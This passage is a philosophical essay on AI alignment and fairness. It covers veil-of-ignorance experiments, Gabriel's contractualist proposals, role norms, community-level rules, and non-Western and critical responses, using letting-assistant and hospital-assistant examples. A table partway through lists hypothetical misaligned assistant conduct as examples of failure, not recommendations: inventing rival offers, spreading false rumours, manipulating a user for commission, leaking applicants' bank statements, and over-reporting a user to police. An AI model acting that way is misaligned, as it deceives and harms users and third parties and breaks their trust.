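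Few people choose maximin when they can pick from a range of distributions. In Hörisch's experiment, only 13.7 per cent of students behind the veil chose the equal division of 4 units each, which gives the worse-off player as much as possible. Twice as many let the dictator keep all 12. Hörisch also reports two other experiments, one of them in India, in each of which about a fifth of participants made choices compatible with the difference principle. In an experiment by Mitchell and colleagues, however, between 65 and 83 per cent chose the difference principle, though their decisions did not affect anyone's pay.

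These differences are too large for any one figure to represent what people choose behind a veil. Their choices depend heavily on the other options, how much equality reduces the total, and whether they are spending real money. In Hörisch's experiment, equality reduced the total from 12 units to 8, so students who rejected it may still have cared a great deal about the worse-off player.

### When the veil favours saving more lives

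In a separate line of research, the veil seemed to make people more utilitarian. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. One used a dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth person off a footbridge into its path. Some participants first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six, and said whether, for purely selfish reasons, they would want the person pushed. Pushing would give them five chances in six of surviving, and not pushing only one in six. When they then judged the original dilemma, they were more likely to approve of pushing than participants who had not done this exercise.

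The researchers checked whether this happened only because the exercise made people think about probabilities. In one experiment, a self-driving car could hit nine pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. People behind the veil had one chance in ten of being the passenger. A comparison group did the same kind of exercise but had nine chances in ten of being the passenger. The people behind the veil were more willing to accept a car that sacrificed its passenger, so the equal chance of being each person seems to explain the effect.

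The veil can also reduce selfish disagreement about a real policy. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (2021), Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked Americans during the pandemic about a hospital with one ventilator left. A 65-year-old had arrived first and a 25-year-old moments later, and whichever patient got the ventilator would live to 80. Without the veil exercise, 66 per cent of participants aged 30 or under thought it acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient, compared with 33 per cent of those aged 60 or over. After the exercise, 62 per cent of both groups thought so. Only 37 older people were left in the veil group after the researchers excluded those who had misunderstood the questions. With everyone included, the figure for older people in the veil group was 55 per cent, which is still a large change.

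These results don't contradict the harvesting game. The veil favoured the greater good here and the worst-off there, but neither the footbridge nor the ventilator dilemma forces a choice between the two. On the footbridge, at least one person dies whatever happens, so the worst outcome is equally bad either way and maximin gives no reason to prefer one option. In the hospital, the worst outcome is dying at 25 if the older patient gets the ventilator, and dying at 65 if the younger one does. Maximin therefore favours the younger patient, as would a utilitarian who wanted to save as many years of life as possible. The ventilator study shows that people behind the veil set aside their own age, but not whether they were following maximin or utilitarianism.

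The experiments are also better evidence about Harsanyi's veil than about Rawls's, because participants knew their chances, as Harsanyi's chooser does. In the harvesting game, the computer assigned the fields at random, so people behind the veil had good reason to think each one equally likely. Rawls's parties don't know their chances, and someone with no idea of the odds might choose more cautiously.

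### What the veil left in view

The veil in the harvesting game hid a single fact, like the screen that some orchestras place between musicians and judges at auditions. Hertwig and colleagues credit these screens with increasing the number of women orchestras hire. Participants in the game still knew their own age, income, religion and moral beliefs, whereas the veil that Gabriel proposed for AI would hide people's moral beliefs as well as their position.

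The harvesting game provides limited evidence about moral disagreement. Political orientation hardly predicted what people chose behind the veil, and Weidinger and colleagues take this as a sign that the veil could help people with different political beliefs to agree. That is encouraging, but participants were choosing who should get help with harvesting trees, and few religions or philosophies have a doctrine about that. Hiding from people which field they will have removes disagreement that comes from wanting a better harvest. It would do much less to resolve a dispute over abortion, where people may disagree sharply even though none of them expects to gain anything.

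The participants were also less varied than the people AI affects. All five studies recruited only fluent English speakers who lived in the United Kingdom and had already completed at least 200 studies on Prolific. Weidinger and colleagues note that veil experiments on other subjects have given fairly similar results in different countries, including in comparisons of the United States with Poland and with South Korea. But similar choices about income do not show that people in those countries would choose the same principles for an AI system. The researchers told Dolan that they would like their experiment repeated across a wide range of regions and cultures. They also pointed out that they had studied only one use of AI, an assistant that distributes a benefit.

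A language model might seem a better candidate for Rawls's chooser, as Neuman argues, because a wealthy person behind a veil still reasons with a lifetime's experience of being wealthy. This is an argument, not an experimental result. Even if a model did choose impartially, it could not replace people in the second half of the harvesting game, because it has no field of its own to return to when the veil lifts. Its choice therefore cannot show whether people would stand by a principle that leaves them worse off.

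### What an experiment can add to a moral argument

Weidinger and colleagues say their results cannot settle which principles AI should follow, and Huang and colleagues say much the same about who should get a ventilator. Frohlich and Oppenheimer, by contrast, think groups in a laboratory can help discover what impartial people would agree on. They argue that philosophers have made little progress on justice because each reasons alone, from one person's experience, and they think this is why Harsanyi and Rawls reached different conclusions from such similar starting points. Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that their findings support consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences.

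The differences between the experiments weaken these hopes. The most popular choice behind the veil was a guaranteed minimum in 1987, the greater good in 2019 and priority for the worst-off in 2023, so treating the most popular choice as the fair principle would have given a different answer each time. Rawls could also reply that he designed his parties to represent free and equal citizens, and that they are not ordinary people with one fact missing. A vote among 2,000 Prolific users therefore neither refutes nor confirms his argument about what the parties would choose.

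Experiments can still test the factual claims on which a moral argument relies. Rawls needed people to be able to keep to his principles, and Gabriel wants principles for AI that are stable over time. If almost everyone abandoned the prioritarian principle once it put them at a disadvantage, that would count against using it, however fair it seemed in theory. Study 2 gives some reason to think that many people would keep to it. Experiments can also show whether ordinary people can use the veil at all. In the harvesting game, about five in six participants understood the rules well enough to be included.

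Experiments can also expose weaknesses in the procedure. On Rawls's account, principles are fair because people choose them under fair conditions. If the wording or the list of options changes what people choose, both are part of those conditions, and somebody has to justify them. In the harvesting game, the researchers wrote the two principles. That is normal in an experiment, but a company that did the same for a real assistant would have made much of the decision before the public took part.

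A better test for a real system would let participants propose their own principles and would describe each option in several ways. It would also give them time to discuss their choice, and would ask them again months later, when the system had affected their income or medical care. Some would probably still reject the result. In study 2, a third of the people who had chosen the prioritarian principle behind the veil gave it up when it no longer suited them. Their earlier choice may show that they once found the principle fair, but a developer who kept applying it to them would still need to give them a reason they could accept now.

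## Does AI need one set of principles, or many?

The assistant in the harvesting game had one job, but a real language model may help a landlord find a tenant and help a patient prepare for an operation, in countries with different ideas of what landlords and doctors owe people. A principle that is fair for one of these uses may be unfair for another.

Anna, for example, pays a company for an AI assistant to rent out her flat. She would accept £800 a month, because one applicant has already offered that much. When Samir applies, she tells the assistant to say, falsely, that someone else has offered £1,100. The company would like to keep applicants' bank statements to train its next model on. Samir did not choose the assistant and has no contract with the company.

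### Two goals that leave Samir out

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, criticise two popular goals for alignment. One is to do what the user intends, which Gabriel had already found insufficient in 2020. The other is to be helpful, honest and harmless, a formula that researchers at the AI company Anthropic proposed in 2021. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, define these three terms. A helpful assistant tries to answer every harmless question. An honest one gives accurate information, including about itself. A harmless one does not cause offence or help with anything dangerous.

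Gabriel and Keeling think both goals are incomplete, because neither gives enough guidance to a system that works in many fields and affects several parties. An assistant that followed Anna's intent would lie to Samir. An honest assistant would not, but Samir might ask it for the lowest rent Anna would accept. Telling him would let Anna down, but if it keeps quiet, he may pay £200 a month more than he had to, and it is unclear whether that counts as harm.

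Gabriel and Keeling also object that neither goal takes seriously the need to justify AI systems to the people they affect, who have different beliefs about value. Samir could ask why a machine he did not choose may treat him in this way. If the assistant serves Anna's intent, the only answer is that Anna wanted it to. The Anthropic researchers had a broader answer because they held that human interests are what ultimately matter. They valued honesty because it makes an assistant more helpful and prevents harm. But someone who thinks lying is wrong in itself would reject that reason, even though he agrees that an assistant should be honest.

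The charge of incompleteness is somewhat unfair to the people who proposed these goals. Christiano never meant intent alignment to answer every moral question, and the Anthropic researchers admitted that their formula did not cover everything. Gabriel and colleagues also grant that it has worked well for chatbots. The objection about justification is more serious, because a longer list of rules would not answer it. A company could write a hundred sensible rules about letting flats, and Samir could still ask why the company was entitled to choose them.

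### Whose claims, and how strong

Gabriel and Keeling describe alignment as the fair treatment of claims. In moral philosophy, a claim is roughly something a person can ask for on her own behalf and that others owe it to her to consider. *Risk and the Unfairness of Some Being Better Off at the Expense of Others* describes one of several accounts of what makes one claim stronger than another. On this account, a person has a claim to a benefit when her well-being is at stake, and her claim is stronger the more she stands to gain and the worse off she is than other people. Samir, who is about to lose his room, would therefore have a stronger claim to the flat than a banker who wants somewhere to sleep after late meetings. The account does not explain Anna's claim to choose her own tenant, which rests on her ownership of the flat.

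Gabriel and colleagues treat alignment as a relation between four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society, which includes people like Samir who do not use the system. They call a system misaligned if it *disproportionately* favours one party at another's expense, or if it harms someone and benefits nobody. Applied to Anna's flat, their eight kinds of failure might look like this:

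| Who gains | Who loses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Anna | Trained to close deals quickly, it talks her into a rent that is too low |
| AI system | Society | It spreads false rumours about other flats so that hers goes sooner |
| Anna | Society | It invents a rival offer to make Samir pay more |
| Developer | Anna | It steers her towards insurance that earns the company a commission |
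| Developer | Society | It passes applicants' bank statements to the company without asking them |
| Society | Anna | It reports all her messages to the police in case she is evading tax |
| Nobody | Anna | It loses the signed lease |
| Nobody | Society | It rejects good applicants whose names contain accents it cannot read |

They do not treat every imbalance as a moral failure. If Anna's privacy settings deprive the company of valuable data, the product might fail commercially without being misaligned. They also assume that assistants of this kind have no moral standing, so it doesn't matter in itself if a user frustrates their goals.

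Keeping Anna's lowest price secret favours her over Samir, but people who negotiate keep such secrets all the time. Deciding whether it favours her "disproportionately" requires a principle that distinguishes fair advantages from unfair ones, and Gabriel and colleagues would look for that principle through a fair process of public deliberation.

### One standard of justification, several sets of principles

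Gabriel and Keeling argue that AI should be aligned with the principles such processes produce, and that these principles will vary with context. Landlords, tenants, developers and other citizens might meet to discuss letting assistants, with nobody able to dictate the result. They might agree that an assistant negotiating for one side must say whom it works for and must not lie, but may keep that side's limits secret. Anna would lose a useful tactic, but the rule would also protect her from lies by a tenant's assistant. The same citizens would probably choose a stricter rule about secrets for an assistant that a clinic provides to its patients, since patients do not expect their clinic to bargain against them.

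On this view, AI needs one standard of justification but can have many sets of principles. The company can tell Samir that people in his position took part in making the rule and had reason to accept it, without having to persuade him that its own moral beliefs are true.

It is less clear how much these principles would settle. One summary of Gabriel and Keeling's argument refers to a "complete" set of them, while the summary of a talk Gabriel gave in Oxford in January 2025 refers only to a "fuller" one. The more modest claim is easier to defend, since people would have to interpret these principles just as they interpret the ethics codes. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites findings that the stated principles either conflict or do not favour one answer in a substantial share of the comparisons people make to train AI.

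The rule for letting assistants has a gap of this kind. If Samir asks whether Anna would take £900, the assistant must not lie, but it may refuse to answer. If it says "no" whenever that is true and refuses otherwise, Samir can work out that a refusal means yes. To keep Anna's answer secret, it would have to refuse every time, even when a "no" would save both sides trouble. The citizens who wrote the rule may never have thought about this.

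### Approximating an agreement

An assistant cannot bring landlords and tenants together each time it meets such a gap. Levine, Franklin and colleagues, including Gabriel, propose a substitute in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025). They use *contractualism* to mean the view that people with different values can identify what to do by working out what they would agree to under suitable conditions. A *resource-rational* system gets as close to that agreement as its time, information and computing power reasonably allow.

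Bringing the affected people together is the most accurate method. Simulating their negotiation, using the system's information about their interests, takes less effort, and applying a stored rule that settled similar cases before takes the least. Anna's assistant could use a stored rule to decide who pays for a broken kettle, simulate a negotiation over the moving-in date, and leave an eviction to the people involved. Levine and colleagues also report an experiment in which a simple prompt encouraged a model to balance effort against accuracy when choosing a method.

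One way they define the ideal agreement is by the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. For an arrangement *x* between *N* people, it multiplies their gains:

Δ*u<sub>1</sub>*(*x*) × Δ*u<sub>2</sub>*(*x*) × … × Δ*u<sub>N</sub>*(*x*)

Here Δ*u<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is the utility person *i* gains compared with not cooperating. The best arrangement has the highest product. The system should choose the method with the highest expected product minus the cost of using it.

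Suppose Samir would pay up to £1,200 a month for the flat, and both he and Anna value money at its face amount. At a rent of £900, Anna gains £100 over her other offer and Samir pays £300 less than his limit, so the product of their gains is 30,000. At £1,000, each gains £200 and the product is 40,000, the highest possible.

The formula for choosing a method has a technical weakness. If the system measured everything in pence instead of pounds, the product for two people would be 10,000 times larger but the cost only 100 times larger, so the system would put more effort into the same decision. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as only one way of making their idea precise.

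A moral problem remains even if someone repairs the formula. If Samir loses his room and has to sleep in his car, he might pay up to £1,400 for the flat. The best rent is then £1,100, where each side gains £300. He pays £100 a month more because he is homeless. Levine and colleagues exclude agreements that rest on deception, manipulation or coercion, but Anna has done none of these. Rawls designed the original position to stop people using advantages like hers.

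In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest a modified version of the theory centred on impartial deliberation. That could help, because people who reason impartially don't have to treat Samir's homelessness as a reason for him to pay more. But the system would then have to judge which bargain Anna and Samir ought to accept, rather than predict the one they would strike.

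Simulation also replaces the people whose agreement is supposed to matter. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) cites the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's distinction between justifying a rule by reasoning on one's own and justifying it to affected people who can argue back. It notes that language models still simulate such deliberation poorly on contested ethical questions. An assistant that imagines Samir's objections may well behave better than one that ignores him. But if it misses the objection he would have made, he needs a way to raise it himself.

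### Lotteries for unequal claims

Even an impartial process must decide what to do when claims differ in strength and only one person can have the benefit. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's 2020 article, defends the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, over the natural answer of giving the benefit to the person with the strongest claim. When the benefit can't be divided, a weighted lottery can at least give each person a chance proportional to the strength of their claim.

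A city's housing office, for instance, may have one flat and three applicants whose claims it rates at 3, 2 and 1. A lottery weighted by these ratings would give them chances of one half, one third and one sixth. An AI system that always chose the applicant with the strongest claim would give the other two no chance.

According to the talk, scale, shared data and the use of similar algorithms by many organisations strengthen the case for some randomness. When the same judgement is copied everywhere, a person with a slightly weaker claim can be permanently excluded. Suppose the applicant rated 1 applies for ten flats and faces rivals rated 3 and 2 each time. If every office ranks people in the same way, he loses all ten. If each flat is allocated by a lottery weighted by rating, he has about an 84 per cent chance of getting at least one.

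But under the lottery, the applicant with the strongest claim loses half the time. That is hard to accept if she has a newborn baby and nowhere to sleep, while the others want a shorter journey to work. Broome himself thought that other considerations could outweigh fairness. Lotteries seem best suited to cases where the claims are close or the office can't measure them well. They also depend on the ratings, and people who disagree about justice will disagree about whether the mother's claim is three or thirty times as strong as a commuter's.

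### The norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that an AI system performing a role for someone should follow the standards appropriate to that role, and that a general-purpose assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant. They oppose what they call the preferentist approach, which they describe as assuming that preferences represent human values well enough, that rational people maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and that AI should align with the preferences of one or more people.

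Their view changes what human feedback means. Someone a developer pays to compare answers may mark Anna's lie as the worse answer, though she would happily tell the same lie herself when letting her own flat. Her choice is evidence of how she thinks a letting agent should behave, not of what she wants for herself, and developers can use many such choices to learn the standard.

Roles can make agreement easier. Anna and Samir may disagree about religion and taxes, but both know roughly what a letting agent may do. For example, an agent may bargain hard but may not invent rival offers. A developer who relies on this shared knowledge does not need to work out either person's whole system of values.

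Established norms can be unjust, however. From 1924 until 1950, the code of ethics of the main American association of estate agents barred members from bringing people of any race or nationality into a neighbourhood if their presence would lower property values. An AI system that learned the norms of the role in 1930 would have learned to keep Black families out. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* groups Zhi-Xuan and colleagues with contractualists who look for norms that diverse stakeholders would endorse. The excluded families would not have endorsed that code. But once a role's norms need such endorsement, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' theory comes close to Gabriel and Keeling's.

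AI can also fill roles in ways no human does. An estate agent who acts for both the landlord and the tenant has a conflict of interest. A single model could act for both sides in a million lettings at once, and its developer could learn the lowest rent that every landlord in the country would accept. Existing norms for human agents do not settle whether this is acceptable, so somebody would have to write new ones.

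Researchers are making it easier to give one model different norms for different settings. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained five models to draft an answer, check it against a list of principles supplied with the task, and revise it if necessary. They then tested the models on principles not used in training. An AI judge preferred the resulting answers to those from ordinary instructions in 82.5 to 94.7 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model.

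This is good evidence that a developer need not build one fixed set of principles into a model. But the judge assessed how well answers followed the principles, not whether the principles were fair. Bell and colleagues also left legal questions out of their tests on new fields because they had trouble validating the judge on them. The method does not appear to weaken a model's existing safety training, even when someone supplies harmful principles, which suggests that local rules can operate within common limits.

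### A quilt of communities

Leibo and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, doubt that people will converge on one set of values or need to. Some disagreements come from mistakes that people could correct. Others come from conflicting interests, different histories and different ways of life, and have persisted despite centuries of intellectual progress. Leibo and colleagues therefore compare progress to sewing a quilt. People invent, negotiate and repair arrangements that let groups with different outlooks live together and cooperate on practical goals. On this view, AI systems could behave differently in different communities.

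There is a good case for letting communities set some rules locally. Suppose a religious community owns 200 of the 10,000 homes in Samir's town, and its members want their letting assistant to arrange no viewings on their holy day. People outside the community have little reason to object, and it would be absurd to settle the matter by a national vote. A bad local rule also harms fewer people than a bad global one, and other communities can learn from the mistake.

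Gabriel could accept all of this, since he too starts from lasting disagreement. But he wants people to reach an overlapping consensus on common principles, whereas Leibo and colleagues emphasise arrangements that work in practice.

LaCroix also treats alignment as something institutions must keep managing. On this view, people should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve this. A system may have the wrong objective, people may lack the information to check it, or it may serve one group while harming another. The community's assistant could do exactly what its members want, and be completely open about it, and still treat Samir badly.

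### When a local rule reaches outsiders

The community might next tell its assistant to let homes only to members. Samir is not a member, so the rule would close 2 per cent of the town's homes to him. If the community owned 6,000 homes instead of 200, the same rule would close 60 per cent, and he might have to leave the town. So whether a decision is local depends partly on how many people follow the same rule. If a popular assistant had the same default settings everywhere, thousands of small private choices could together have nearly the same effect as a housing policy.

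People also disagree about what counts as an effect on outsiders. Members of the community might complain that an assistant harms *them* when it helps their neighbours rent to unmarried couples, because their children grow up seeing this as normal. Gabriel and colleagues discuss Mill's harm principle, which defines harm as injuring particular people or setting back important interests in which they have rights. This definition would probably rule out the community's complaint and might support Samir's. But someone has to decide which interests come with rights, and the community may reasonably want a say in that decision.

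Local rules may also fail to protect the community's own members. A young woman may want to rent a home in her own name against her parents' wishes. The elders have a better case for applying their rules to her if she can leave. If their assistant manages all 200 homes and refuses to give her a reference, leaving becomes harder.

Other decisions are easier to classify. An assistant that helps someone make a dangerous virus threatens people in every country, and no community has the right to impose that risk on everyone else, even if its own members approve. Local norms alone also cannot settle how AI works in a society's major institutions, for the reasons Gabriel gave in 2022.

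*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* suggests a test for decisions that people with different values have to live with. It observes that people often have good reason to accept decisions by unelected public health officials and car designers. Democratic institutions oversee these decision-makers indirectly, and the decision-makers can give reasons that affected people can challenge. Under this test, Samir could learn why the town's assistant had turned him down and appeal to someone outside the community. He and the elders would not have to share a religion, but the person hearing his appeal would need a standard for deciding which reasons were good enough.

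### Whether rules for coexistence are fair principles

That standard would be a common principle for people who disagree about many other things. The town's communities might agree, for example, that each may set rules for its own homes as long as its assistant does not lie to outsiders and members are free to leave. Leibo and colleagues could call this a seam in the quilt, and Gabriel could call it a fair principle for one limited subject. If every community supports the agreement for its own moral reasons, the two positions differ little.

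The two views lead to different conclusions when one group is much stronger. The community with 6,000 homes could offer to open 5 per cent of them to outsiders if the smaller communities open half of theirs. The smaller ones might accept because their members work in the town and cannot easily move. The agreement would succeed in managing the conflict peacefully and allowing everyone to cooperate, even though the smaller communities would have accepted it only because they were weak.

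Leibo and colleagues could reply that people can renegotiate bad terms as part of the continuing work they describe. People sometimes do, but arrangements that favour the strong can last for centuries, so instability cannot be the only thing wrong with them. A critic of the town's agreement needs some idea of fair terms, and that idea would have to make sense to the large community as well as the small ones.

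Gabriel's approach has a similar difficulty, because the communities may share no idea of fairness specific enough to divide up the homes. They still need a rule while they argue, and an unequal truce may be better than none. Rawls thought people could come to believe in terms they had first accepted only as a truce. After the Reformation, Catholics and Protestants in parts of Europe tolerated each other because neither side could win, and later generations came to believe in toleration. A developer could likewise start with terms that the communities merely put up with, provided that the smaller communities can reopen those terms and the developer does not treat acceptance as proof of fairness.

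## Is the proposal a Western liberal doctrine?

Some people who reject the proposed principles also reject the idea of fairness behind them. Gabriel wants principles that people with different beliefs could accept, but he took most of his methods from an American philosopher who wrote mainly for liberal democracies. Critics make four separate complaints: the proposal starts from a liberal idea of the person, it counts only people who already accept liberal terms, its idealised reasoning hides domination, and its supposedly shared ground is Western.

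Suppose a company sells hospitals in many countries an AI assistant that gives patients their test results. Grace, a patient at one of these hospitals, has a gene variant that greatly raises her risk of breast cancer. Each of her two sisters has a 50 per cent chance of carrying it too. Grace wants the assistant to keep the result from her family, and the company must decide whether her wish is enough reason for it to do so.

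### Free and equal persons

Gabriel shares Rawls's premise that people are free and equal. For Rawls, citizens are free because each can form and revise her own idea of a good life and make claims on her own behalf, and equal because each has these abilities to the degree needed to take part in society. On this premise, the result belongs to Grace. The assistant may explain the danger to her sisters and offer to help her write to them, but she decides whether to tell them.

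Other traditions start from relationships. *Ubuntu*, a word from southern Africa, refers to an ethical outlook often summed up as "a person is a person through other persons." Sabelo Mhlambi, in *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), argues that the harms of automated decisions are fundamentally violations of this relational personhood. According to Wright's *Research summary* (2020), Mhlambi wants to replace the belief that rationality makes someone a person with the view that relations with others do. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) applies this view to data, arguing that if information about one person affects others, an individual cannot fully exercise the rights over it alone. Grace's result is partly information about her sisters' bodies. An assistant designed on this view might treat her sisters as parties to the decision and press for a family meeting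 instead of taking her refusal as final.

Confucian philosophers also start from relationships. In *Dao, Harmony and Personhood* (2012), Pak-Hang Wong sketched an ethics of technology based on harmony and a relational idea of the person. The bioethicist Ruiping Fan went further in a 1997 article, defending an East Asian principle of *family determination*. Under this principle, the family makes medical decisions together, and a doctor may tell the family bad news before telling the patient. On Fan's view, the assistant could tell Grace's parents first and let the family decide what she should hear.

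The gap between the liberal and the Ubuntu answers may be smaller than it looks. In 2020 the High Court in London ruled against a woman who had sued her father's doctors for not telling her that he had Huntington's disease, which each child of a carrier has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting. But the judge held that the doctors had a duty to weigh her interest in knowing against his confidentiality. A liberal can therefore protect Grace's sisters as individuals with interests of their own, but would find it much harder to accept that Grace's parents should learn her result before she does.

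Rawls answered the complaint that he misunderstood human beings by saying he meant "free and equal" as a description of citizens' standing in politics. He accepted that people may find it unthinkable to see themselves apart from their religion or family. His example was Saul of Tarsus, who became Paul the Apostle on the road to Damascus. Such a conversion changes a person's life but doesn't affect their rights as a citizen. Grace could likewise tell the assistant to give every result to her parents first.

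A Confucian could answer that this treats her family as an option, when her duties to them bind her whether or not she chooses them. The assistant also needs a default for patients who have said nothing, and no default is neutral. *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?* argues that the drive for profit threatens African values of relationality and dignity, and the company would illustrate this worry if it simply chose the default that sold best.

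There is still a good argument for letting Grace decide. A patient with the right to decide can hand it to her family, but if her family already has that right, she may be unable to get it back. This argument gives weight to a person's ability to change her mind, which is itself a liberal value. So the complaint about the starting point is correct, even if the starting point can be defended.

### How much of an African ethic conflicts with Rawls

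The philosopher Thaddeus Metz sets out what African values might require of AI in a chapter of Okyere-Manu's *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021). He raises four objections to building AI that maximises utility, as utilitarianism recommends. One is based on human dignity, which he says forbids a self-driving car from running down a pedestrian to get two dying passengers to hospital in time. Another is based on self-sacrifice, and holds that a parent may set a care robot to save her sick child before herself in a fire, even if saving the parent would produce slightly more well-being.

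Many African thinkers ground dignity in a person's relationships or in a vital force that comes from God, and Metz argues that any such view will support human rights. Rawls could agree with both points, because an overlapping consensus needs people who reach the same rights from different starting points.

Metz's third objection is that family comes first. On this view, a household robot should save its owner's mother before a visitor, whereas a utilitarian would tell it to make whichever rescue does more good. This need not conflict with Rawls either, since he did not expect people to treat relatives and strangers alike in private life. But an official who programmed a public ambulance service to collect his own mother first would violate Rawls's principles.

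The last objection, about group rights, is harder to answer. Metz points out that the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights gives rights to peoples as well as individuals, including rights over natural resources. The company may want to train its assistant on the genomes of a small people whose members have all agreed. If the people as a whole has a right over this information, individual consent is not enough. In 2017 San communities in South Africa published a code of research ethics, after geneticists had studied San genomes with the consent of individuals but not of community leaders. Some liberals can support such a code. Will Kymlicka, for example, defends group rights for minorities because he thinks people need a secure culture to make meaningful choices. But he would protect the group for the sake of its members, whereas some African philosophers think the group matters in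 itself.

Metz calls his arguments "equivocal" when applied to Kantian ethics, which is closer to Rawls than utilitarianism is. He also denies that a society's values are right just because most of its members hold them. He consults African thought because he thinks any long-standing tradition probably has some insight to offer people outside it.

Scholars also dispute who can speak for that tradition. Kinfe Yilma (2025) observes that writers who apply Ubuntu to AI almost always assume that it is a pan-African system and clear enough to guide them. Etieyibo (2016), in *African Philosophy in the Eyes of the West*, uses Metz's account of Ubuntu to illustrate a culturally imperialistic way of doing African philosophy. A company that replaced Rawls with one version of Ubuntu for the whole continent could impose values on many Africans.

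Mhlambi is more interested in how people build AI. He told an interviewer that a process seeking fairness and consensus "is always going to be slow", and that this is fine (Berkman Klein Center, 2020). Gabriel could agree, since in 2020 he listed an ethic of mutual recognition and collective bonds among the reasonable candidates for AI alignment, and linked it to Ubuntu in a note. But he treats it as one belief among many that free and equal people may hold, whereas Mhlambi offers it as an alternative account of what people are.

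### Who counts as reasonable

Rawls's reasonable citizens keep to fair terms and do not force their own doctrine on others, because they accept what he called the *burdens of judgment*. These are the ordinary causes of disagreement among careful people, such as conflicting evidence. An intelligent and kind person can be unreasonable in this sense. Grace's uncle would be if he believed that God gave men authority over women's health and wanted the law to enforce it.

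The political theorist Chantal Mouffe criticised this test in *The Democratic Paradox* (2000). She agreed that a democracy must exclude some views, but objected that Rawls presents the exclusion as a requirement of morality and reason, when it is a political decision liberals have made in their own favour. She thought that every consensus depends on somebody's power and leaves somebody out. She argued that democracy should preserve conflict between *adversaries*, who accept each other's right to fight for their views and do not expect to agree.

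Suppose the company asks 1,000 people whether patients should get their own results first, and 700 say yes and 300 say no. The company then excludes 200 of the 300 as unreasonable because they think men should decide for women. Support rises from 70 per cent to 87.5 per cent, though nobody has changed their mind. If the company published only the second figure, Mouffe's complaint would be fair.

Rawls acknowledged that political liberalism is a moral view. He also did not think that unreasonable people lose their basic rights merely for their beliefs. The uncle may still vote, worship and publish his opinions, but his objection does not count against the justification of a law. Mouffe cannot offer him much more, because she expects adversaries to share a commitment to liberty and equality, however differently they interpret those values. She would also exclude him, but would want the company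 to admit that it had taken a side, which it could easily do by publishing both figures and its reason for leaving people out.

### What Rawls conceded to non-liberal peoples

Rawls was more accommodating towards whole societies. In *The Law of Peoples*, he argued that liberal peoples should treat some non-liberal ones, which he called *decent*, as equals. A decent people is not aggressive and respects a short list of human rights. Its officials sincerely believe that the law serves a common idea of justice, and they consult every group before making decisions. His imaginary example is Kazanistan, a Muslim country where religious minorities may worship freely but only Muslims can hold the highest offices. Rawls thought it would be disrespectful to demand that such a country adopt liberal institutions.

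Rawls's short list of human rights includes rights to life, to personal property, to freedom from slavery and to some liberty of conscience. He put the opening statement of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights, in a separate category of liberal aspirations. Gabriel cites *The Law of Peoples* when he allows that non-liberal societies may follow principles of their own. Yet Gabriel's proposal for the whole world starts from a premise that Rawls thought decent peoples did not have to accept. This is better evidence of a liberal bias than Rawls's nationality.

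Gabriel could drop the premise and follow Rawls's book instead, but that would have a drawback. Suppose Kazanistan's health ministry consults women's associations and then orders the assistant to give a woman's results to the head of her household. Under Rawls's view, liberal peoples should tolerate the rule if it violates none of the rights on the short list. Kok-Chor Tan argued in *Toleration, Diversity, and Global Justice* (2000) that this kind of toleration concedes too much. Rawls would not let citizens of a liberal state impose such a rule on one another, so it is hard to see why it becomes tolerable abroad. A woman in Kazanistan may object to the rule as strongly as Grace would, and respect for her people does not protect her from it.

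Rawls was thinking of what one state may demand of another, and he had good reason to fear powerful states that set out to reform weaker ones. A company, by contrast, can decline to build the setting without sending an army or imposing sanctions. Gabriel held in 2020 that developers may need to build in limits on oppressive practices even where these are popular, which supports refusing. But if the hospital has no other way to interpret its tests, the women whose privacy the company wanted to protect might get no results at all.

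### Ideal theory and existing domination

The philosopher Charles Mills objected to how Rawls reasoned about justice, regardless of the country he applied it to. In *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology* (2005), he distinguished abstraction from idealisation. Every theory abstracts by leaving things out, as a map of a hospital omits the colour of the walls. An idealised theory also describes its subject as better than it is. Rawls treated society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage and mostly assumed that its members obey just rules.

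Mills replied that the United States and the European empires were not cooperative societies of this kind. He had argued in *The Racial Contract* (1997) that they rested on an agreement among white people to treat everyone else as less than full persons. A theory that assumes cooperation leaves out what slavery and segregation took from people, so it cannot be used to work out what they are owed. Mills thought this omission served the people who had benefited.

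The hospital assistant shows how this could happen with AI. Geneticists have collected most of their reference data from people of European descent, so tests return uncertain results more often for patients of African descent. Suppose the assistant can interpret 95 of every 100 results from white patients and 85 of every 100 from Black patients. It treats like cases alike, because the same data always gets the same answer. An engineer who assumed society was just might look no further. Mills would ask why so much less is known about Black patients and who should pay to correct it.

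Charles Mills wanted to keep liberalism and the veil of ignorance. In *Contract and Domination* (2007), written with Carole Pateman, he imagined parties who know that their society has a history of racial domination but do not know their own race. They would choose principles for repairing the damage. In the hospital's case, they might require the company to collect the missing data before it sells the assistant. Gabriel could adopt this version of the veil without changing much else in his second route.

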